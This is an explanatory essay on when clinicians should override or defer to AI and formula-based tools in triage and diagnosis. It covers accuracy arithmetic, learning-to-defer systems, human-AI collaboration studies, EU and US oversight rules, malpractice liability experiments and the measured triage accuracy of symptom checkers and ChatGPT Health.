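Suppose a formula makes a yes-or-no prediction for 1,000 patients and is right about 800. A doctor overrides it for 20 patients because of some unmistakable fact and is right about 18. The number of correct predictions rises to 800 + 18 − 2 = 816. Encouraged, the doctor overrides it for another 180 patients on hunches and is right about 35% of them, or 63. The number of correct predictions falls to 816 + 63 − 117 = 762, and the patients would have been better off if the doctor had never intervened. The hunches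 were better than chance at finding the formula's mistakes, since 35% of them were right and the formula was wrong about only 20% of patients. But an override improves accuracy only if the formula is more likely than not to be wrong about that patient.

Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it. They thought clinicians who overrode it less often might do better than the formula, but said researchers had yet to test this properly.

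Overrides are harder to score in triage, because simply counting the right and wrong ones treats a needless scan as being as bad as a missed perforation. With the previous section's 5% threshold, a doctor can be right to order a scan against the software's advice even when the disease is unlikely. To cancel a scan that the software advised, the doctor should be more than 95% sure that the patient doesn't have the disease. Meehl's warning therefore applies most strongly to overrides that lower the urgency. English nurses lower the urgency of most of the 111 calls that reach them, though they start from a deliberately cautious pathway.

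### Deciding task by task

A hospital may have software that reads electrocardiograms better than its junior doctors and a chatbot that plans discharges worse than they do. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework for choosing the workflow for each task separately, based on how accurate the AI is relative to the clinician and whether the two make different errors. These two factors define four zones, each with its own workflow.

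A doctor and a program can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. Suppose they each make a yes-or-no decision about the same 100 patients, and each gets 80 right.

| | Same 20 errors | 10 errors shared | No errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| They disagree | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Right if a coin settles disagreements | 80 | 80 | 80 |
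| Right if three in four disagreements go the right way | 80 | 85 | 90 |

Disagreements between the doctor and the AI expose every mistake if the two err on different patients, but none if they err on the same ones. Even then, a disagreement helps only if the doctor has some way to tell who is right, such as a further test or a senior colleague. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* suggests treating the AI like a colleague with slightly different expertise, whose advice a doctor would weigh by that colleague's past record and confidence about the case.

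Deciding when to overrule the program is harder for a doctor who is less accurate than it is. Suppose the program assesses 90 of 100 patients correctly and the doctor 70, and they never make an error on the same patient. They disagree about 40 patients, and the program is right about 30 of those. If the doctor has the final say, the pair will do better than the program alone only if the doctor settles more than 30 of the 40 disagreements correctly.

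Pooling works better when there are many possible answers, as with a list of diagnoses. Two wrong lists are unlikely to contain the same wrong disease, so a diagnosis that appears on both deserves more weight. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that combining one physician's list with one LLM's list was more accurate than using either alone. Even the weakest LLM, which was less accurate than the average physician, helped. The researchers combined the lists themselves, so a doctor working from the same two lists might not gain as much.

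A clinic that applied the two tests might settle on workflows like these:

| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI clearly more accurate | Follow the AI, and check that its inputs are correct | Follow the AI unless the clinician disagrees, then get a further test or opinion |
| Clinician as accurate or better | The clinician decides, and the AI adds little | Each judges separately, then the clinician investigates any disagreement |

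To find the right box, the clinic needs the clinician's and the tool's answers for the same patients, along with the correct answers. Vendors usually have only average accuracy figures, which don't show whether the clinician and the tool are wrong about the same patients.

### Software that learns when to hand over

Software can also make the choice patient by patient. The simplest version passes a case to a clinician whenever its confidence is low, but some of those cases are just as hard for the clinician. A better method, called learning to defer, trains the software on past cases that include both the clinician's answer and the correct one. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "ask the expert" as one more answer the program can give. The program learns to give that answer when the expert is more likely to be right than the program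 is, after allowing for the cost of the expert's time.

Here is an invented example with 100 patients:

| Patients | Software right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with a typical illness | 95% | 90% |
| 20 taking drugs that hide symptoms | 70% | 85% |
| 20 with vague complaints | 55% | 50% |

The software alone gets 82 patients right, and the doctor alone gets 81. A program that hands over whenever its confidence is low passes the last two groups to the doctor, which raises the total to 84. A program that has learned where the doctor does better passes on only the patients taking drugs. This raises the total to 85 and takes half as much of the doctor's time.

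In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a related system on past mammograms. The system learns which range of an existing AI's scores should send a scan to a radiologist. Compared with the usual British practice of two human readers, it would have cut false alarms by 25% and radiologists' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. These figures come from a simulation, for a task in which the radiologist and the AI both work from the image.

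Such a system can miss a patient like the woman with abdominal pain. If nobody has entered her steroids, her inputs look typical, and the system keeps her case with high confidence instead of handing it to the clinician. It can learn to hand over cases whose inputs are unusual, but a broken leg is by definition missing from the inputs. The system also has to be retrained whenever the clinician or the algorithm changes, which is a problem with LLMs that their makers replace every few months.

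### Doctors and models together

Much of the recent argument began with a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). In late 2023, they gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases. All the physicians could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

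Some of the doctors may have seen good advice and rejected it, but they also used GPT-4 quite differently from the researchers. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians got no training, and five of the 25 with access had never used an LLM. The scoring also gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model does without tiring. The study used only six cases, which is very few. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, which scored 97%. But their statistical analysis showed that its lead over the physicians without AI could have been anything from about zero to 41 points.

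BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) contrasts such results with the "fundamental theorem" of informatics, which it presents as the claim that a human and a computer together outperform either alone. Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, claimed only that a person does better with an information resource than without one, and Goh and colleagues' trial did not find even that improvement.

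In a more recent study, *First, do NOHARM* (first posted in 2025 and since expanded), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American generalists to write management plans in April 2026. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists electronically. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions beforehand, and an automated grader penalised plans for leaving out useful actions or including harmful ones, with larger penalties for more serious harm.

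The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but still scored below many of the leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's answers, so the physicians must have contributed useful actions that the model's answers lacked. This is the strongest evidence here that physicians and a current model make different errors. However, the physicians' chats with GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two messages per case, and a fuller prompt might have left less for them to add.

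Part of the gap may also reflect how much people write. The researchers concede that the grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it, and that many omissions involved counselling or follow-up. A busy doctor may intend to arrange follow-up without typing it. But following a model's advice exactly could still have caused severe harm, mostly through omissions, in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%.

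Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that they could compare unlike tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which of them was better. When the people were, the combination did better than the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

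Two tasks from one experiment show the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People asked to identify birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That fits the arithmetic above, in which the weaker judge has to settle most disagreements correctly to avoid lowering accuracy.

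The same team has since automated the review and extended it to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, in which people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only a small share of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the authors warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

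Both reviews may make combinations look slightly worse than they are. The "better performer" in each experiment is whichever scored higher, sometimes by luck, and a clinic can't choose with hindsight. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that most never told participants whether they had been right. It also found, tentatively, that those that did tended to show better results. A clinician who uses one tool for years and hears what happened to the patients might learn when to trust it.

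The choice of comparison matters at least as much. If patients will see a doctor anyway, the useful question is whether AI improves the doctor's decisions, and both reviews suggest that it usually does. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, favours this test. If a health service could let the software decide alone, it should also ask whether the doctor improves on the software. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that people can pass the first, easier test by always following a superior AI, which raises the question of why they are involved at all. Emanuel and his co-authors ask the same question, and the reviews mostly support them on tasks where the AI has a clear and proven lead.

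### What the written record leaves out

Most of these comparisons gave the person and the AI the same text. This tests them fairly on Meehl's second job, combining information, but leaves out the work that only someone with the patient can do.

The best-known recent example comes from the 2026 paper by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science*. They took 76 patients from a Boston emergency department and asked OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internists for up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. These are the shares of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

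| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The lead at triage is impressive, especially for a model from December 2024 that OpenAI has since replaced. But Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, that the model and the internists worked from a triage record containing the patient's main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. So "AI alone" meant o1 plus a nurse who had seen, questioned and measured the patient. By the time of admission, the record also held other doctors' examination findings, test results and reasoning. The model's score had by then risen by 14 points, and its lead over the first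 internist had shrunk from nine patients to two.

Neither internist saw the patients, so we can't tell from the study whether seeing them would have made up the shortfall of nine diagnoses at triage. A triage note for the woman with abdominal pain would give her temperature and perhaps her steroids, but probably not how slowly she climbed onto the trolley. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out sights and sounds that clinicians routinely use, such as signs of distress.

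The task also differed from triage. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the study didn't test whether o1 could recognise who could safely go home. A diagnosis doesn't settle how soon a patient needs help, and the authors say that emergency decisions often depend more on urgency and immediate treatment than on diagnosis. In a separate test on teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than the physicians did.

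Meeting the patient does not always help. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview. An interview can leave a vivid impression that does little to predict the outcome, and the woman's cheerfulness on the phone might have misled a nurse in the same way. But Grove and Meehl (1996) attributed the few studies in which clinicians did better partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having had more information than the formula. Extra information seems to help when it bears directly on the outcome, as a rigid abdomen does, and much less when it is a general impression.

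The NOHARM same-text comparison carries over fairly well to a specialist answering a colleague's electronic question, who works mainly from the written record. It carries over less well to a nurse on the phone, who can hear the patient's breathing, and least well to a doctor at the bedside. AI can also collect some of the information itself. The JAMA essay cites a study in which Google's AMIE system interviewed simulated patients, though it could not physically examine them. Physician raters judged its questioning about the patients' complaints favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for human physicians, according to Medical Economics.

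LLMs change the broken-leg problem in one respect, because the doctor can tell them about an unexpected fact. A fixed score has no place for such a fact, so the doctor must either ignore it or override the score. With a chatbot, the doctor can add that the patient takes steroids and moves stiffly, then ask again. In Meehl's terms, the doctor collects the information and the model combines it, though the doctor still has to notice the stiffness and recognise that it might matter. To test whether this works better than the doctor's own judgement, a trial would need to compare doctors who have examined their patients, a model given those doctors' notes, and the doctors and model working together.

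## Letting the clinician judge first

A third approach hides the software's output until the clinician has made an assessment, then uses it as a check. Its supporters can accept that a formula or model is often more accurate on the facts it is given, but they argue that the clinician can examine and question the patient, can learn what the patient wants, and will have to answer for the result.

### The case for judging first

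Under this approach, the emergency doctor sees the 61-year-old woman before opening her deterioration score. The doctor watches her climb stiffly onto the trolley, presses on her abdomen, asks about her tablets and writes "possible perforation, scan". The score is below the alert level. Because the two disagree, the doctor looks for a reason and realises that the steroids may be hiding a fever. A doctor who had seen the reassuring score first might have examined her less carefully. If the doctor had written "stomach bug" and the score had been high, that would also have been a reason to go back to the bedside.

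A doctor who reads the software's output before assessing the patient is more likely to make the same mistakes, so comparing the two opinions is less likely to reveal errors in either. Having the doctor write down an assessment first also gives the clinic the separate answers it needs to compare the doctor with the software.

A patient's preferences can change the right decision even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In the earlier example, the woman had a 9% chance of serious disease and the threshold for a scan was 5%. Suppose she tells the doctor she dreads scanners and considers a needless scan twice as bad as the example assumed. The threshold rises from 1 / (1 + 19) to 2 / (2 + 19), or 9.5%, and going home with clear instructions about when to return becomes a reasonable choice. Software with a fixed threshold applies its developers' view of how bad a needless scan is to every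 patient.

The argument from accountability is partly about fairness, because a doctor who must defend a decision to a patient, a regulator or a court should be the one who made it. It is also about incentives, since people who expect to be questioned have a reason to check their work. But a clinician who takes full responsibility for a decision can still be less accurate than a formula.

### What medical councils expect

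The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, says in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are "responsible for the decisions they take" when they use AI. It expects them to discuss the technology with patients, including its uncertainties and the alternatives, and to work within the limits of their competence. They must also report incidents in which software has put someone at risk or could have done so.

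The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, issued in March 2026, likewise leaves doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions. Under the guidance, they should also be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the particular patient. In Malaysia, according to MIMS's *AI in healthcare*, the medical council's 2025 guideline stresses understanding the technology well enough to explain decisions to patients, which is a demanding standard for a doctor using an LLM.

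These are professional standards, not statutes, but regulators can act on complaints about AI. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that Britain's Nursing and Midwifery Council received its first four AI-related referrals in 2025 and another in 2026, and that one of them has led to a full investigation.

The GMC's expectations don't require doctors to form their own judgment before reading a chatbot's answer. A doctor who reads the answer first and then thinks hard about it can meet all of them. The expectations support giving the clinician the final say, which is a weaker position than having the clinician judge first.

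### The EU's law on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems and places duties on their makers and users. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, stop them, override them in any particular case, and "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally also requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medicine, so a hospital could comply while showing every doctor the output before they form their own judgment.

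A triage tool can count as high-risk because it is used in emergency services or because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The emergency examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and chatbots that triage people in a mental health crisis. They also include software that flags life-threatening calls to a human call-taker, even though the call-taker makes the decision. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that some tools will qualify on both grounds, and that adding a clinician's review does not take an emergency triage tool out of the high-risk class. The guidelines it describes are a non-binding draft.

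The oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to emergency triage tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for tools that are high-risk as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

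The duties may shrink further for medical devices. The same regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects patients well enough that the Commission can limit requirements such as Article 14. A separate proposal, described in Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, would remove medical devices from the high-risk requirements by default. The European Parliament hopes to vote on its position early in 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

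### American rules on decision support

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's latest guidance on which software qualifies. Software has to meet four criteria. One excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. Another concerns whether the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, and for exempt software this review in effect replaces the agency's.

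This makes automation bias a legal question, because a right to review the reasoning only protects people if clinicians use it. The 2022 guidance automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has now removed most of that language, and will consider the urgency of the decision and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the recommendation. A sepsis alert that requires action within minutes will therefore still be less likely to qualify for the exemption than a tool for planning a routine appointment.

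The exemption covers only software meant for professionals. According to the CITI Program, software that advises patients or their caregivers generally counts as a device. A symptom checker could therefore be a device when a patient uses it at home but exempt when a doctor uses it.

| Rule | Whom it mainly addresses | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British and New Zealand professional standards | Doctors | In effect, though not statutes |
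| EU duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Makers and users of AI | Binding now, with no fixed level of knowledge required |
| EU oversight duty, emergency triage tools | Makers | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU oversight duty, medical devices | Makers | Binding from 2 August 2028, unless narrowed first |
| US exemption for decision support | Makers | Law since December 2016 |
| FDA guidance on that exemption | Makers | Not binding |

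The doctor treating the woman in the north of England is outside both the EU and the United States, so only the GMC's standards in this table apply.

### Four cases and two lawsuits

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. Whether there was a breach depends on what a reasonable practitioner would have done. Software adds a second opinion to the record, and there are four ways things can go:

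| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The patient does well, and a claim is unlikely | The patient is harmed, and the doctor had a warning |
| Advice is wrong | The patient is harmed, and the doctor missed the error | The patient avoids harm, and a claim is unlikely |

When a doctor rightly rejects wrong advice, there is no injured patient to bring a case, so judges and juries see the overrides that went badly. This gives clinicians a distorted picture of how often overriding is a good idea. Experiments on liability also leave out the successful overrides, because they too begin with a harmed patient.

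Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran the first such experiment in March 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. In the story, an AI system recommends either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 where a higher rating means less blame.

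Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. These are the average ratings:

| AI's advice and the physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
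|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, followed (advice wrong) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, followed (advice wrong) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected (advice right) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Usual dose, rejected (advice right) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, but its other statistics confirm the smaller number.)

All four groups judged the physician most harshly for rejecting advice to give the usual dose, which meant departing from both the software and common practice. When the software recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it and giving standard care did not clearly protect the physician. Lawyers had expected physicians to be safest giving standard care, whatever the software recommended.

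The legal incentive to accept AI advice seems to have shrunk among Americans, although Tobia and colleagues predicted that it would grow as AI became more common. The penalty for rejecting advice to give the usual dose was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 points in 2023. The question wording and recruitment differed between the two surveys, so this may not be a real change in attitudes, but it doesn't support the prediction.

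Choosing a chemotherapy dose is very different from triage, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, the riskiest override would be to cancel a scan that the software recommends and that doctors would ordinarily order. Ordering a scan that is usual for such a patient, despite a reassuring score, should be safer. This matches the earlier conclusion that lowering the urgency needs more certainty than raising it.

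These ratings also cover only part of a doctor's legal risk, as both papers acknowledge. The chance of losing a case is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being found liable if harm occurs. Suppose that, if harm occurs, the chance of being found liable is 30% for a doctor who followed the advice and 60% for one who rejected it. A doctor with good evidence that the advice is wrong puts the risk of harm at 10% for following it and 2% for rejecting it. The chance of losing a case is then 3% for following it and 1.2% for rejecting it. With these invented liability figures, rejecting the advice is legally safer whenever it cuts the risk of harm by more than half.

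### Jurors and the order of reading

Two American experiments bear more directly on who should judge first. In one, by Bernstein and colleagues, a radiologist misses a bleed in the brain. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that half the participants sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and notably more did so when the AI had found it. Telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the first figure from half to a third. An AI finding that the doctor missed can therefore strengthen the patient's legal case, even if it came too late to improve the patient's care.

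The other experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, changed only the workflow. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario, in which a radiologist misses a bleed that the AI flagged and the patient gets a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse. The radiologist either reads the scan once, with the AI's result already available, or reads it alone first and then again with the AI's result. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one read, compared with 53% after two.

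This is the best legal argument for judging first, although the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Jurors apparently gave credit for diligence, which is reasonable, but a hospital could have radiologists read scans first to protect itself in court without knowing whether this prevents any injuries, which only trials that measure errors can show.

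We have to rely heavily on experiments here because, as Tacconelli and colleagues write, there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI. Nobody can say with confidence whether following a well-tested tool will count as a defence, or how a court would divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the maker. English judges decide negligence claims without a jury, so the American results are an especially weak guide to English rulings.

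The legal advice could also change. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics in October 2025 that the safest use of AI "for now" is to confirm a doctor's own judgement. She added that jurors may come to see following the AI as reasonable, even when it departs from traditional practice. If they do, fear of lawsuits will push doctors to follow the software rather than use it to confirm their own judgement.

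### Responsibility without the means to detect errors

The main objection to this approach is that a duty to oversee software doesn't make anyone able to spot its mistakes, and studies of clinicians shown wrong advice support this concern. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because people trust accurate systems more and check them less.

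An invented example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a triage tool is wrong about 20 of 1,000 patients, and a nurse doubts half of its wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones. The nurse then has 10 + 98 = 108 doubts, of which about 9% are justified. If the tool improves until it is wrong about only 5 patients, the same nurse has about 102 doubts, of which about 2.5% are justified. A nurse who learns from experience will stop doubting the tool and miss its remaining errors.

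Clinicians still remain responsible. Nazem (2026) reports in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that research by MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors, found concern that badly introduced tools could leave clinicians responsible for the software's errors. Some of those errors come from faults that no one at the bedside can see, such as a question the developers never included or an alert threshold set too high. Contracts can add to clinicians' liability, and Medical Protection, another defence organisation, advises them to be cautious about agreeing to cover an AI supplier's losses if a patient sues.

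Defenders of oversight reply that the rules already divide responsibility. The GMC expects the people who create, test and update a technology to remain responsible for that work, whether they are developers, employers or doctors. But the GMC does not regulate medical technology and keeps no register of software companies, so it cannot strike one off.

The EU's version has more force. Article 14 puts the first duty on the maker, and the Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* gives examples of inadequate arrangements, such as an override that a nurse can use only by going to a superior. These duties would help with blame as well as safety, since a clinician could point to the training or authority that the hospital failed to provide. But the Act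 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and people can know about a bias and still have it.

A better reply is that judging first changes the clinician's task. The nurse in the example above has to find errors among mostly correct recommendations. A clinician who has already written down an urgency level only has to notice when the algorithm's level is different, and software can flag that automatically. This addresses inattention, but it can't reveal a mistake that the clinician and the software both make.

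Judging first also requires a rule for disagreements. The software is no help to a doctor who always keeps the original assessment, and there is no reason to judge first if the doctor will always switch to the software's answer. A sensible rule would be to recheck the facts on which the two differ, use the more urgent level in the meantime, and ask a colleague before lowering it. This takes time, so a busy department would probably have to reserve it for decisions where a miss could be serious.

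Some clinicians currently can't judge first. The nurse who rang the woman on Saturday evening already had the website's urgency level, which had determined how soon she would call. Hiding the level from her screen would help only a little, because a nurse who has to ring someone back within the hour can roughly guess the level.

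## How reliable the recommendations are for a given patient and place

The nurse who rang the 61-year-old woman had to start from the urgency level chosen by the 111 website. How much she should rely on it depends on how often such levels are wrong for patients like this one, which a tool's overall accuracy doesn't reliably show. For example, one chatbot that researchers tested over three days in January 2026 gave the right urgency for 93% of one group of cases and 35% of another.

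### Symptom checkers from 2015 to 2020

In 2015 Semigran and colleagues entered 45 vignettes (written patient cases) into 23 free symptom checkers. The correct diagnosis came first in 34% of evaluations, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a later systematic review. Physicians who worked through 43 vignettes put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time. The checkers did better at triage, with 57% of their advice correct. According to The limbic, a medical news outlet, they were right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of cases that needed a doctor less urgently, and 33% of cases suitable for self-care. Most of the errors were therefore overcautious.

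Symptom checkers had become less cautious by 2020, when Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, tested 22 of them on the same 45 cases used in 2015. Median triage accuracy was 56%, close to the 59% of 2015. But the 2015 checkers had made 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error, and the 2020 checkers made only 1.1. The 2020 checkers also missed more than 40% of the emergencies. A reassuring result had therefore become much less safe to rely on, which a clinician looking only at the accuracy figure would have missed.

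The two tests differ in ways that may account for some of this. Schmieding and colleagues left out unpopular apps and added details to the cases. Where a checker gave separate advice for each diagnosis, they scored the advice for the first one listed, whereas Semigran's team had scored the most urgent. That rule affected only three apps. Schmieding's team also found that no app beat laypeople at both recognising when someone needed emergency care and recognising when self-care was enough.

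Accuracy varies more between products than it has changed over time. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a comparison of 12 checkers in which triage accuracy ranged from 22% to 72%. A nurse therefore can't infer much about the checker her patient used from an overall figure of about 55%.

### Tests with real patients

Vignettes give testers clear facts to enter, but a frightened patient may answer the same questions quite differently. Studies of real patients are scarcer and mostly small. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a 2022 systematic review, found only ten studies of any kind, the largest with 214 patients or vignettes. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser, Cohan and colleagues, 2022) reported that tens of millions of people used these tools each year, with little evidence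 on how accurate they were when patients used them for urgent problems. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) still described the safety data as limited.

Existing results vary widely. In one study at a student health centre, the checker's classification agreed almost perfectly with the clinicians' diagnoses. But the researchers had data on only 59 students, all of whom were later treated at the centre, so the data could not have included students who stayed at home because of wrong advice from the software.

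*Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports accuracy of 45% to 75% in emergency departments, with too many missed emergencies. It also describes a newer self-triage tool that identified more of the high-urgency patients than nurses using the Manchester Triage System, a standard set of rules, but also over-triaged more patients. The study of NHS 111 calls described earlier, which found 74% sensitivity, is far larger than any of these, but it covers a telephone service in the first months of a pandemic.

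### ChatGPT Health and its four emergency vignettes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the company reported within weeks that about 40 million people were using it daily. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days after the launch. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, and the finding received wide publicity.

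One study tested a chatbot on 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as pulse and blood results. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. In each of the resulting 960 conversations, the prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The chatbot had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

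Three physicians had set the correct triage level beforehand, and for half of the vignettes they accepted only one level. In that half, ChatGPT Health was right in 35% of responses when the patient could stay at home, 93% when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, 77% when the visit should be within 24–48 hours, and 48% when the patient needed the emergency department.

The last group contained four vignettes, which covered two diagnoses. One was an asthma attack that had only partly responded to an inhaler. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Four vignettes in 16 variants make 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 33 of them. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, later gave six other models the same prompts,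 using one variant of each vignette and running it twice per model. These are the numbers of under-triaged responses:

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (52%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

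The group is so small because the physicians often accepted two levels. For suspected appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and ten other scenarios, they counted both "emergency department now" and "a doctor within 24–48 hours" as correct, and ChatGPT Health gave one of those answers 99.5% of the time. The result for the small group covers only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors came from the asthma scenario, so "misses half of emergencies" is a misleading summary.

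Before publication, a reviewer questioned the small number of emergency vignettes, according to the study's peer-review file. The researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. The researchers concluded that it handles classic presentations well but fails when the danger depends on how an illness will progress. The reviewer replied that the original emergencies covered only two conditions, that asthma accounted for most of the errors, and that the 960 responses were hardly separate tests because the 16 variants barely changed the answers.

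### How the answer format changes the result

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that the prompt had caused some of the errors, because patients don't normally ask a chatbot to answer with a letter. They ran all 60 vignettes through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four formats. For two of the formats, an LLM rewrote the cases in words a patient would use while keeping every fact, and a physician checked the results.

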